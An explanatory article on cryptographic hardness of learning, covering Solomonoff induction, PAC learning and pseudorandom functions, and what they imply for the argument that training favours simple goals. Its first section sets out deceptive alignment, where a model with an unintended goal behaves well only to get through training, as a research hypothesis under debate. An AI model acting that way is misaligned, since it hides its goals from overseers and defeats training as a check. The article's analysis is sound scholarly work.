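# Cryptographic hardness of learning and the argument that trained networks favor the simplest goal

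## Two kinds of learner and a claim about learned goals

Cryptographic hardness of learning is a body of results in theoretical computer science about functions that are easy to describe and quick to compute, but that no fast algorithm can learn from examples. The results hold if standard cryptography is secure. They go back to the early 1980s, when a new definition of "learnable" required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps. They show that no practical learning algorithm can match Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that has unlimited time and learns any function with a short description. This matters to a debate in AI safety because some predictions about the goals a neural network will acquire in training depend on the length of each goal's description.

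### Descriptions and their lengths

A program that prints a string of bits is an exact description of that string, since running it reproduces the string. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. For example, the Python line `print("01"*500000)` prints a million-bit string that repeats 01. The line has eighteen characters, or 144 bits, so on a machine that runs Python the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 144 bits.

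If you toss a fair coin a million times, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string of results will print it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of n bits and at most 2^(n−c) programs of n−c bits or fewer, so only about one string in 2^c can have a program that saves c bits. The chance that some program saves even 20 bits on a string of coin flips is below one in a million. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for very short ones.

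The definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes a trillion years counts the same as one that finishes at once. This is partly why nobody can compute it in general. A search through the short programs will reach some that are still running, and no method can always tell whether they will ever stop. *Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps. A computer can find it by running every short program for that many steps, although the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, conclude that the classical measure "is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning". They call for a theory of time-bounded descriptions and a theory of how hard those descriptions are to find.

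Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses description length to make forecasts. It treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of about 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. The forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that mixtures of this kind are updated after each observation by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights.

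Suppose that "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits to write and "repeat 01 fifty times, then print zeros" takes 30. The shorter program starts with 2^10 (roughly a thousand) times the weight of the longer one. This ratio stays the same through the first 101 bits because the two programs make identical predictions up to that point. If bit 102 is a 0, the shorter program's weight falls to zero, and the longer program then has more weight.

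No computer can run this procedure in full. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that the same is true of any predictor that eventually converges on every computable sequence. If a computer could run such a predictor, it could also compute the forecast at each step and write down a bit to which the forecast gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never converge on it.

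### What examples cost and what computation costs

A learning algorithm is practical only if it finishes in a reasonable time. Complexity theorists call an algorithm *efficient* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, as n² or n³ does, and they allow it to make random choices. Trying every key of n bits is not efficient, because it takes up to 2^n attempts. At n = 128, n³ is about two million, while 2^n is about 3 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

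*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) built this standard into the definition of learning by counting a class of functions as learnable only if some algorithm can find a good approximation to any member in a polynomial number of steps. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out the form now usual, called *PAC learning*, for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives random inputs together with the outputs of an unknown function from a known class. With probability at least 1−δ, it must produce a hypothesis that differs from the function on at most a share ε of new inputs from the same source. The definition must allow for the error ε because a sample of reasonable size will miss rare inputs, and for the failure probability δ because an unlucky sample may be unrepresentative. The hypothesis need not have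 the same form as the original function, so long as a computer can evaluate it quickly.

The number of examples that a learner needs (its sample cost) and the time it needs to turn them into a hypothesis (its computation cost) are separate quantities, and they can be very far apart. Suppose the class contains N functions. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs will agree with m random examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m. Adding this up over all N candidates shows that

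m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples suffice to rule out every bad candidate at once, with probability at least 1−δ. Any function in the class that still fits the sample is then good enough. Since ln N is proportional to the number of bits it takes to single out one member of the class, the sample cost grows only with description length. For a class of 2^128 functions, with ε and δ both at one percent, the formula gives about 9,300 examples.

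The number of examples needed does not determine how long it takes to find a function that fits them. The parities on 128-bit inputs form a class of 2^128 functions. Each parity has a secret set of positions and outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in those positions. Every example gives a linear equation about which positions belong to the set, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such systems, finds a parity that fits all 9,300 examples almost immediately. A cipher with a 128-bit key also gives a class of 2^128 functions, one for each key. The formula gives the same number of examples, but for a good cipher nobody knows a way to find the key that is much faster than trying keys one after another. Servedio states more generally that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, though the algorithm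 takes exponential time.

Solomonoff induction learns from few examples but puts no limit on computation. Training a neural network is limited by both. A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. Gradient descent takes a batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, and calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect that error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next batch.

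Each step requires arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of weights times the batch size. If the network, the batches and the number of steps all grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, so does the total arithmetic, and training is an efficient algorithm in the sense above. A theorem about what no efficient algorithm can learn therefore applies to gradient descent too, whatever the design of the network.

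Gradient descent may also have limits of its own. The gradient, the list of those calculated effects, is an average over examples. Theorists model learners that work from averages using *statistical queries*. Instead of seeing single examples, the learner requests the average of some quantity over the data and receives an answer with a limited error.

### Functions that pass for random

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines a *one-way function* as one that is easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Given only the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. *Negligible* means smaller than one over any polynomial in the input length, once the inputs are long enough. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate. Computers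 do it quickly, but nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers that recovers the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but the cryptography people use depends on them.

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers define this precisely using a *distinguisher*, an algorithm that reads a string and either accepts or rejects it. Its *advantage* is the difference between its acceptance rates on the generator's output and on truly random strings, and for a pseudorandom generator every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. The two sources differ greatly in Kolmogorov complexity. A million bits from a generator can be described by the generator's code and the seed, perhaps a few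 thousand bits in all, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. Finzi and colleagues stress that the two still look alike to an efficient observer without the seed.

A *pseudorandom function* extends the same idea from strings to functions. A short random key picks it from a family of functions that are all quick to compute. Suppose an algorithm can submit inputs of its choice and read the outputs of either such a function or a truly random one, whose outputs are all set by coin flips. If the family is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two it is querying with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This is true even though the family is a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Servedio points out that with n-bit keys and inputs and one-bit outputs, the family has 2^n members, while there are 2^(2^n)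 possible functions.

The everyday example is a block cipher with a secret key. AES, the cipher that protects much of the traffic on the web, uses the key to turn one 128-bit block into another. To an outsider who can have any blocks encrypted but does not know the key, the results should look random. AES fits the definition only approximately. It never sends two different blocks to the same result, as a random function occasionally would, though it takes about 2^64 queries to notice. AES also has fixed key sizes, while the definitions concern keys of growing length, so confidence in it comes from decades of failed attacks and not from a theorem.

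Valiant noted the connection with learning in the same 1984 paper. If a cipher withstands an attacker who can choose the messages, no efficient algorithm can learn its encryption function, even approximately, although anyone with the key can compute it easily. It is enough to assume that one-way functions exist, because cryptographers know how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function and a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator (*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*).

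### The claim about goals

Many different functions usually fit the same training data but give different outputs on other inputs. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these functions over another. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. Color and form separate the training examples equally well, but when the colors are swapped, the network classifies by color. He sees a similar ambiguity in goals. A model that pursues the goal its developers intended can be indistinguishable throughout training from a model that has some other goal and behaves well only to get through training.

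According to the *simplicity argument about goals*, a version of which appears in that talk, training tends to select the goal with the shortest description among those that fit the training data. What developers want may take many bits to specify, whereas a model that behaves well for ulterior reasons could have almost any long-term goal, including one with a very short description. If the argument is right, training will therefore favor goals nobody intended. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the network's algorithm. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, describes this measure as closely related to Kolmogorov complexity.

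The objection from cryptographic hardness is that Solomonoff induction favors the shortest description, while training is an efficient algorithm. If one-way functions exist, there are functions with short descriptions that no efficient algorithm can learn. A short description would then not guarantee that training can find a function, so an argument that predicts a network's goal from description length alone would need a further reason to think that training can find that goal.

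## How Solomonoff induction learns a pseudorandom function

Solomonoff induction can learn a cipher with a secret key from a few thousand examples. This follows from a theorem that it makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program that produces the data, even if the data go on forever.

### The mixture and its error bound

Picture a universal machine that reads its program from a tape, and fill the tape with the results of fair coin tosses. The mixture's probability for a string x, written M(x), is the chance that this machine prints something beginning with x. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that this chance equals a weighted sum over programs. The tosses spell out any particular program of L bits with probability 2^−L, so

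M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out any program whose opening bits already print x, since otherwise the same tosses would count twice. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more.

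If a program of L bits prints the actual sequence, its term stays in the sum however long the sequence gets, so M never falls below 2^−L. A forecast's *log loss* is log2(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that came up. The loss is 1 bit when q is one half, 2 bits when q is one quarter, and about 0.015 bits when q is 99 percent. The probabilities of the successive bits multiply to M of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to log2(1/M), which is at most L. Each time the mixture favors the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 1 bit. It can therefore favor the wrong bit at most L times.

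If we encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with a good cipher under a secret key and keep the first bit of each result, no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the resulting string from coin flips. If the cipher's code takes 5,000 bits to write down and the key has 128 bits, a program that prints the string takes about 5,128 bits, including a short loop that counts. The mixture therefore makes at most about 5,128 mistakes, so it gets at least roughly 99.5 percent of the first million bits right. On real coin flips, it would keep getting about half the bits wrong.

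Hutter states the bound slightly differently. If we subtract the mixture's probability for the correct bit from 1 at each step and add up the results over the whole sequence, the total is at most L × ln 2, or about 3,550 for the cipher. A learner that guessed each bit at random according to the mixture's probabilities would make at most that many mistakes on average.

The theorem limits how many mistakes happen in total, but not when they happen. After a long run of ones, for instance, the mixture assigns a high probability to another one. But as Hutter points out, the probability of a zero rises at positions that have short descriptions, such as 2^20. The program "print ones up to position 2^20, then a zero" is shorter than one that specifies an arbitrary seven-digit position, so it has more weight in the mixture.

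A similar bound holds when the data come from a program that makes random choices. No predictor can avoid all loss on such data, so the bound is on the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the program. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, review the derivation. For a program of s bits, the expected extra loss over the first m observations averages at most about s/m bits per observation. They also show that any predictor that works for all such programs, even one with unlimited time, needs a number of observations at least proportional to s. So for a fixed accuracy, no universal predictor can learn from much less data than Solomonoff induction needs.

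### Predicting labels only

Learning a function from examples differs slightly from continuing a sequence, because the learner is given each input and predicts only its label, then sees the correct one. Hutter treats this as a single sequence in which inputs and labels alternate. But if the inputs are random 128-bit blocks, no short program prints that sequence, because the program would have to contain all the blocks.

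In *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), the learner predicts only the labels. Each program reads the current input and outputs a probability that the label is 1. When the label arrives, the learner updates the weights in the usual way. Every program is T bits long and starts with weight 2^−T. Shorter descriptions still get more total weight, because an L-bit program can be padded to T bits in 2^(T−L) ways, and the padded copies together have weight 2^−L. The rest of the proof is the same as before. If an L-bit program computes the labels from the inputs, the total log loss on the labels is at most L bits. Noise in the labels adds unavoidable loss.

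For the cipher, let the label be the first bit of the encrypted block. There are 2^128 possible blocks, and the learner mispredicts at most about 5,128 labels, whichever blocks it sees and in whatever order. Bushnaq stresses that this bound needs no assumption about how the inputs arise, whereas PAC learning guarantees accuracy only on new inputs from the same source. If the inputs switched from a million random blocks to blocks made almost entirely of zeros, the same bound would apply to the total number of mistakes across both phases, though some of them could come right after the switch.

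If the inputs do come from one fixed source, the bound also gives a PAC-style guarantee. The learner makes at most 5,128 mistakes in 513,000 predictions, an error rate of at most one percent. If it stops updating at a randomly chosen point among those predictions, its expected error on new inputs is therefore at most about one percent.

### When only the key is unknown

Most of the 5,128 bits are needed to identify the cipher. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the cipher and lacks only the key. Hutter handles background knowledge by putting it on an extra tape that every program can read. With the cipher's code on that tape, the shortest program for the labels needs little more than the 128 bits of the key.

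Here the learner can list all 2^128 keys instead of programs. For each new input, it predicts the label given by the majority of the keys that have been right so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining keys. The true key is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most 128 mistakes. Sterkenburg proves a general theorem that the total log loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log2(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. The bound here is also 128, in bits of log loss, because the true key has no loss and, with equal weights, its w is 2^−128.

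The worst case of 128 mistakes is unlikely. If every wrong key guessed each label at random, each label would eliminate about half of the remaining wrong keys, whether or not the majority predicted it correctly. After 100 labels, about 2^28 wrong keys, or 268 million, would remain. They would split almost evenly on the next input, so the majority vote would be right only about half the time. After 148 labels, the expected number of wrong keys remaining would be about 2^−20, or one in a million. The learner would go from guessing to near certainty within about twenty labels, after about 64 mistakes.

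The figure of 148 is an idealization that treats the wrong keys' predictions as random guesses, which is reasonable for a good cipher. If wrong keys agreed with the true key noticeably more than half the time on average, an outsider could predict labels better than chance by using a randomly chosen key. The PAC formula gave about 9,300 examples for a class of this size because it allows for a harder case. In that case, a bad candidate differs from the true function on little more than one percent of inputs, whereas wrong keys of a good cipher differ on about half.

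All 148 inputs and labels fit in 2.4 kilobytes, but computing the vote requires trying all 2^128 keys. As calculated earlier, that takes about ten trillion years even at a billion billion keys a second. Collecting the labels first and then testing keys one at a time is only about twice as fast, since the search still covers half the keys on average.

Hutter counts uncomputability among the problems of Solomonoff's theory, and Hirahara and Nanashima call it a major caveat. But when the cipher is known, a dozen-line program could compute the vote, because the list of keys is finite and the cipher finishes quickly for each one. A real learner fails here because searching through the keys takes too long.

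### Why the full mixture is uncomputable

If the learner doesn't know the cipher and must consider every program, uncomputability does matter. M(x) is a sum with infinitely many terms, and some programs run forever without it becoming clear whether they will print x. A computer can approach the sum from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x, but it can't determine how much weight is still missing. The forecast is a ratio of two such sums, so the estimate of it may rise or fall as the computation continues.

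Putnam's diagonal argument, given earlier, shows that no computable predictor can match the mixture's guarantee. For any computable predictor, the argument constructs a computable sequence in which the predictor gave each bit at most an even chance. If the predictor's code takes 10,000 bits, a program that prints the sequence needs that code and a few more lines, perhaps 10,200 bits in all. The mixture would then make at most about 10,200 mistakes on the sequence, while the predictor loses at least 1 bit at every position, so its total loss grows without limit.

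The vote over keys is computable, so the argument applies to it too. Labels that always match the minority vote defeat it, but after at most 129 of them no key agrees with them all, so the cipher could never have produced them. The limit of 128 mistakes holds for every key, which is all a learner facing a known cipher needs.

The full scheme still fails under a weaker requirement. Sterkenburg considers predictors whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, with no way to determine how close the approximation is. A program can defeat such a predictor by printing ones until the estimated probability of another 1 passes one half, then printing a 0 and starting again. The estimate must eventually pass one half because the predictor is supposed to learn every computable sequence, including those that continue with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor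 gives the correct next symbol a probability below one half infinitely often.

Anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument defeats. Limiting program length and running time makes the mixture computable, and Bushnaq proves a weaker error bound for a version of this kind. This would not help with the cipher, because there are about 10^1544 programs of up to 5,128 bits, far more than there are keys.

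### Whether short programs deserve the credit

Sterkenburg doubts that the error bound vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. He argues that the mixture is reliable because its list includes every computable hypothesis with some positive weight, and he finds it unclear what the preference for short programs adds. He also cites a theorem that any mixture that assigns positive weights to the full list by a computable rule, even one that seems to have nothing to do with simplicity, can also be written as a mixture that weights programs by length on some universal machine.

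The cipher partly supports him. All keys have equal weight in the vote, so simplicity plays no role. The learner still succeeds because the true key is on the list and the learner checks every key against the data.

With an infinite list, however, the weights can't all be equal, since they must add up to no more than one. Some hypotheses have to start with tiny weights, and if the correct hypothesis starts with weight w, the guaranteed limit on mistakes is log2(1/w). A rule that gave the right cipher and key a weight of 2^−1,000,000 would still learn the labels eventually, because the correct hypothesis is on the list, but the guarantee would allow a million mistakes instead of 5,128, so learning might take far more data.

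Hutter argues for weighting programs by length in particular. If a program can compute a rival set of weights, the length-based mixture's bound is worse than the rival's by at most the length of that program, up to a constant. For example, a learner that already knows the cipher can put a weight of 2^−128 on each key and make at most 128 mistakes. Describing those weights means writing down the cipher, which takes 5,000 bits, and adding the two numbers gives the length-based mixture's bound of 5,128. So a learner that weights programs by length has a bound not much worse than that of any competitor with a short description, provided that it can run all the programs. The argument doesn't show that short programs are more likely to be true.

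### The choice of machine

The figure of 5,000 bits depends on the language. The code shrinks to a few bits on a machine that has this cipher as a built-in instruction, and it could be several times longer on a machine with awkward arithmetic. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defense of Solomonoff's theory, acknowledges that for any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1.

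Defenders reply that switching machines adds at most a constant to the length of the shortest program, a result called the *invariance theorem*. The constant is the length of an interpreter that runs one machine's programs on the other. If the interpreter takes 3,000 bits, the limit on mistakes for the cipher rises from 5,128 to at most 8,128, and the limit for any other data source also rises by at most 3,000.

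The reply is weakest when data are scarce. Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, which makes the sequence long. Sterkenburg adds that the theorem applies to ever longer sequences after two machines have been fixed. If someone starts with a particular sequence and then picks the machines, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Even with two fixed machines, the forecasts need not converge for every sequence.

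To exclude rigged machines, the *Treatise* proposes accepting only "natural" ones, meaning those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. It also admits that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that two defenses of Solomonoff induction are incompatible. One plays down the choice of machine by pointing to what happens in the limit of endless data, and the other answers the charge of uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. They conflict because no computable approximation behaves like the full mixture in that limit.

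For the cipher, the choice of machine changes the 5,000 bits but barely affects the 128 bits for the key. Suppose the machine is fixed first and the key is then chosen by 128 coin tosses. By the usual counting argument, the chance that the machine has a description of the key at least 20 bits shorter than the key is about one in a million. No machine gives most keys short descriptions, and the vote over keys doesn't depend on the machine.

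## Why no efficient algorithm learns a pseudorandom function

The vote over keys learns a good cipher from about 148 labels, but it has to try all 2^128 keys. If the cipher is a pseudorandom function, no other method can learn it efficiently either. An efficient learner that predicted the outputs even slightly better than chance could be used to distinguish the cipher from a random function, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do.

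### The definition

Write F_s for the function that an n-bit key s picks from a family of efficiently computable functions, each of which turns an input of k bits into an output of some fixed length. Let s be a random key, and let R be a random choice from all the functions with the same input and output lengths. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient distinguisher A, the advantage

|Pr[A accepts when it queries F_s] − Pr[A accepts when it queries R]|

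is negligible in n. The distinguisher knows everything except the key. It can choose each query in light of the earlier answers, and it may run for much longer than the function itself takes.

Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* also gives a quantitative definition. A family is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if no circuit with at most t logic gates has an advantage above ε. No family can meet this definition for every t and ε, because a distinguisher can try every key in about 2^n steps, or test just one guess at the key and have an advantage of about 2^−n.

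Functions that are both quick to compute and random-looking are hard to find, though either property alone is easy to get. Parities are quick to compute, but three queries can distinguish them from random functions. For any inputs x and y, let z be the input with ones exactly where x and y differ. A parity always outputs 1 on z if its outputs on x and y differ and 0 if they agree, whereas a random function follows this rule only half the time. Bogdanov and Rosen consider the opposite extreme, a family of 2^n functions picked at random from all possible functions. Almost any such family would pass for random, but its members would almost certainly be too complicated to compute efficiently.

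### Building a function from a generator

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) showed how to get both properties from any one-way function. The main step starts from a pseudorandom generator G that turns n random bits into 2n bits. G0(s) denotes the left half of G's output on the seed s, and G1(s) denotes the right half.

For 3-bit inputs, picture a binary tree that branches three times. The key s is the label of the root. To label the two nodes below it, run G on s and give the left half of the output to the left child and the right half to the right child. Each child's label then serves as the seed for the two nodes below it, and so on. The bottom row has eight leaves, one for each 3-bit input, and the label of a leaf is the function's output on that input. A 0 in the input means "go left" and a 1 means "go right", so

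F_s(010) = G0(G1(G0(s))).

To compute this output, we run G on the key and keep the left half, run G on that half and keep the right half of the result, then run G once more and keep the left half. We don't need to compute the rest of the tree. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2^128 leaves, far more than any computer could store, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of G. For a one-bit label, we can keep just the first bit of the leaf.

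We can use a *hybrid argument* to prove that the outputs of Goldreich and colleagues' construction look random. The argument changes the real tree into a random one in small steps. In the real tree, only the root's label is random. The first step replaces the labels of the root's two children with fresh coin flips, and G computes everything below them as before. The second step replaces the four labels one level down, and the third replaces the eight leaves, so the outputs are then those of a truly random function.

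Each step takes a node whose label is random and hidden from the distinguisher, and replaces its two children's labels, which were G's output on that hidden label, with fresh coin flips. An algorithm that noticed the change could distinguish G's output from random strings. The 3-bit tree has seven nodes above its leaves, so seven replacements turn the real tree into the random one. The distinguisher's advantage against the function is therefore at most seven times the best advantage an efficient algorithm can have against G. Anyone who saw a label above the leaves could compute every leaf below it, so those labels must stay hidden, and they do because the function outputs only leaves.

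A distinguisher that makes q queries follows only q paths down the tree, so at most q nodes on each level affect the answers it receives. *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction* therefore bounds the distinguisher's advantage by q times the input length times the generator's ε. Counting every node instead would make the bound useless for 128-bit inputs, where the tree has about 2^128 nodes. For about a million queries (2^20) on 128-bit inputs, the factor multiplying ε is 2^27. If no efficient algorithm has an advantage above 2^−80 against the generator, then none making that many queries has an advantage above about 2^−53 against the function. The factor grows only polynomially with key length, so the bound is negligible whenever ε is.

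### From a learner to a distinguisher

Suppose that F_s outputs one bit, and that some efficient learner, trained on F_s for a random key, predicts 60 percent of new labels correctly on average. We can use it to build a distinguisher that has access to an unknown function f, which is either F_s or R:

1. Run the learner, and answer every request for data by querying f.
2. When the learner has finished, pick a new input x at random and get the learner's prediction for it.
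3. Query f on x, and accept if the prediction was right.

If f is F_s, the distinguisher accepts 60 percent of the time. If f is R, a separate coin toss determined the label of x, and nothing the learner saw depends on that toss, so any learner's prediction is right half the time. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore 10 percentage points, and running it takes only slightly more computation than running the learner. Since efficient distinguishers have only a negligible advantage against a pseudorandom function, no such learner exists.

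The learner might have already queried x, so Bogdanov and Rosen subtract a small correction, t/2^k, where t is the size of the learner and k is the input length in bits. For a learner of size one million and 128-bit inputs, the correction is about 3 × 10^−33.

The same argument rules out learners far weaker than PAC learning requires. A learner with 51 percent accuracy lets us distinguish the function from a truly random one with an advantage of one percentage point, which is more than pseudorandomness allows. Any efficient learner's average edge over guessing must therefore be negligible.

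Servedio describes a variant that uses several fresh inputs to estimate the hypothesis's accuracy. If the distinguisher tests 1,000 inputs and accepts when more than 550 predictions are right, a hypothesis with 60 percent accuracy passes more than 99.9 percent of the time. Against a random function, any hypothesis passes less than 0.1 percent of the time. The distinguisher's advantage therefore rises from 10 percentage points to more than 99. This variant also works when the learner succeeds for only some keys. If the learner reached 60 percent accuracy for one key in a hundred and failed on the rest, the advantage would still be at least about one point. An efficient learner can therefore succeed for only a negligible share of keys.

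The learner in this argument only has to predict the function's outputs, not recover its key. The distinguisher has an even easier task, because it only has to distinguish the function from a random one. Being able to do this doesn't always help with prediction. For example, if a function writes every bit of an otherwise random-looking output twice, anyone can tell it from a random function at once, but nobody can predict its outputs.

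In 1984, Valiant described the connection between ciphers and learning as "circumstantial evidence from cryptography" that not every function with a polynomial-size circuit is learnable, and he mentioned a recent result that established this if factoring large numbers is intractable. He also concluded that if only fairly simple concepts are learnable from examples, a teacher can teach a complicated one only by building it up from simpler ones, which the teacher must identify, name and put in order. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant later interpreted the theorem of Goldreich and colleagues informally to mean that, if a one-way function exists, a function with a small circuit is not necessarily efficiently learnable.

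Working systems depend on this unlearnability. Two people who share a key s can authenticate messages by attaching the tag F_s(m) to each message m. An eavesdropper who tries to forge a tag for a new message after collecting many messages and their tags faces the same task as the learner. With a 128-bit tag, the forger's chance of success exceeds 2^−128 by at most a negligible amount. Bogdanov and Rosen therefore regard every learning algorithm as a potential attack on a cipher. If an algorithm is said to learn some class of functions, they recommend testing it on any candidate ciphers in that class.

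### Choosing the inputs or the form of the answer

The proof above also covers learners that choose their own examples. The distinguisher can query f on any input, so it can pass on any request the learner makes, including one that depends on earlier answers. Choosing its inputs therefore doesn't help the learner, as long as it is tested on an input it hasn't queried.

PAC learning requires success on every input distribution, but the proof uses only the uniform one, from which it draws the test input x. An efficient learner cannot predict the labels even if it knows in advance that x is uniformly random and is allowed to do badly on every other distribution.

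The proof also works for any kind of hypothesis the learner produces, whether a formula, a neural network or an arbitrary program, as long as it runs efficiently. This is because the distinguisher only runs the hypothesis on x and checks the output.

A pseudorandom function is hard to learn whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, but some other hardness results in learning theory depend on restricting that form. Servedio gives the example of rules that consist of three conditions joined by OR, where each condition is a list of requirements joined by AND. He shows that a learner that must state its hypothesis in this same form cannot be efficient, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns the problem of coloring a graph with three colors into a set of labeled examples. However, any such rule can be expanded into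 a long list of requirements joined by AND, each of which offers three alternatives. Valiant's 1984 paper contains an efficient algorithm for learning lists of this kind, so the rules can be learned efficiently if the learner may state its hypothesis as such a list.

### Learning from random examples only

Most learners don't choose their examples. A *weak pseudorandom function* family is one that no efficient distinguisher can tell from random when the distinguisher, too, sees only random inputs with their outputs. The reduction still works if the distinguisher gives the learner all but one of its examples, tests the learner's prediction on the last one, and accepts if the prediction is right. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn a weak pseudorandom function from random examples.

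Every pseudorandom function is also a weak pseudorandom function, because a distinguisher that can choose its queries can choose them at random. The converse is false. Suppose a pseudorandom function has a 128-bit key and one-bit outputs, and we replace its outputs on the first 128 inputs with the bits of the key. A learner that can choose its inputs can request those 128 outputs, which give it the key and therefore the whole function. If the inputs are random 128-bit blocks, each example has only a 2^−121 chance of revealing a bit of the key, so the change gives almost no help to a learner that cannot choose its inputs.

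Queries also help with functions that nobody designed to be hard. Suppose a rule on 1,000 input bits depends on only ten of them. A learner that can choose its inputs can change one bit at a time, see which changes affect the label, and soon find the ten bits that matter. From uniformly random examples, the fastest algorithm that Servedio reports takes roughly n^(0.6k) steps for k relevant bits among n, or about 10^18 steps in this case. Nobody has proved that this much time is necessary, but the gap suggests that a rule may be hard to learn from ordinary data even if a learner that could run its own experiments would find it easily.

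### The assumption, the key and the key length

The theorem rests on an unproven assumption. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because pseudorandom functions exist only if P ≠ NP, which no one has proved. P is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If P equaled NP, an algorithm could efficiently find a key that fits any sample of labels whenever one exists. Such a key always exists for 148 labels from the cipher but almost never for 148 coin flips. A distinguisher could therefore tell the two apart by searching for a key and accepting if it found one.

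P ≠ NP may not be enough to guarantee that pseudorandom functions exist. It means that for some problem in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, but those instances could be so rare that a randomly chosen key would almost never produce one. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on random instances, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist. Pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do, so the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist.

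The theorem also concerns a random member of a family. For any single key, some efficient learner succeeds by ignoring the data and printing the function with that key built in. Bogdanov and Rosen therefore define pseudorandomness only for a function with a random key. No single efficient learner succeeds for more than a negligible share of keys, and building in more keys barely helps. A list of a billion 128-bit keys would cover about one key in 3 × 10^29.

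Prior knowledge can make a pseudorandom function easy to learn, but only if it contains information about the particular key. Knowing how the cipher works doesn't help, because the security guarantee already covers distinguishers designed with that knowledge. The theorem applies in full if the designer chooses the learning algorithm before the key is randomly generated.

Finally, the theorem is about what happens as keys grow. For a cipher with a fixed 128-bit key, trying all the keys takes a fixed number of steps, so the definition of an efficient algorithm does not exclude even that search. Security must instead be stated as a conjecture about the number of steps an attack needs, such as the claim that no attack on AES with fewer than 2^100 steps has an advantage above one percentage point. The reduction still works with such figures. If training a network took 2^70 steps and the network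 then predicted 60 percent of the first bits of AES outputs, the training run plus one more query would be an attack with about the same number of steps and an advantage of 10 points, so the conjecture would be false.

Nobody can derive such conjectures from standard assumptions for the ciphers in everyday use, and a cipher can turn out to be weaker than its key length suggests. Bogdanov and Rosen give the example of DES, a cipher from the 1970s with a 56-bit key. Biham and Shamir found an attack that learns DES from about 2^47 chosen queries in a similar amount of time. That is about 140 trillion steps, 512 times fewer than the number of keys. A function built from a generator by the tree method can be proved pseudorandom if the generator is secure. Real ciphers have no such proof, but the tree method has to run the generator once per input bit to compute each output.

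### What an efficient learner ends up with

An efficient learner can still fit its training data without error, for example by storing a million labels in a table. But it can't predict new labels, which raises the question of what a model trained to give probabilities would learn to output.

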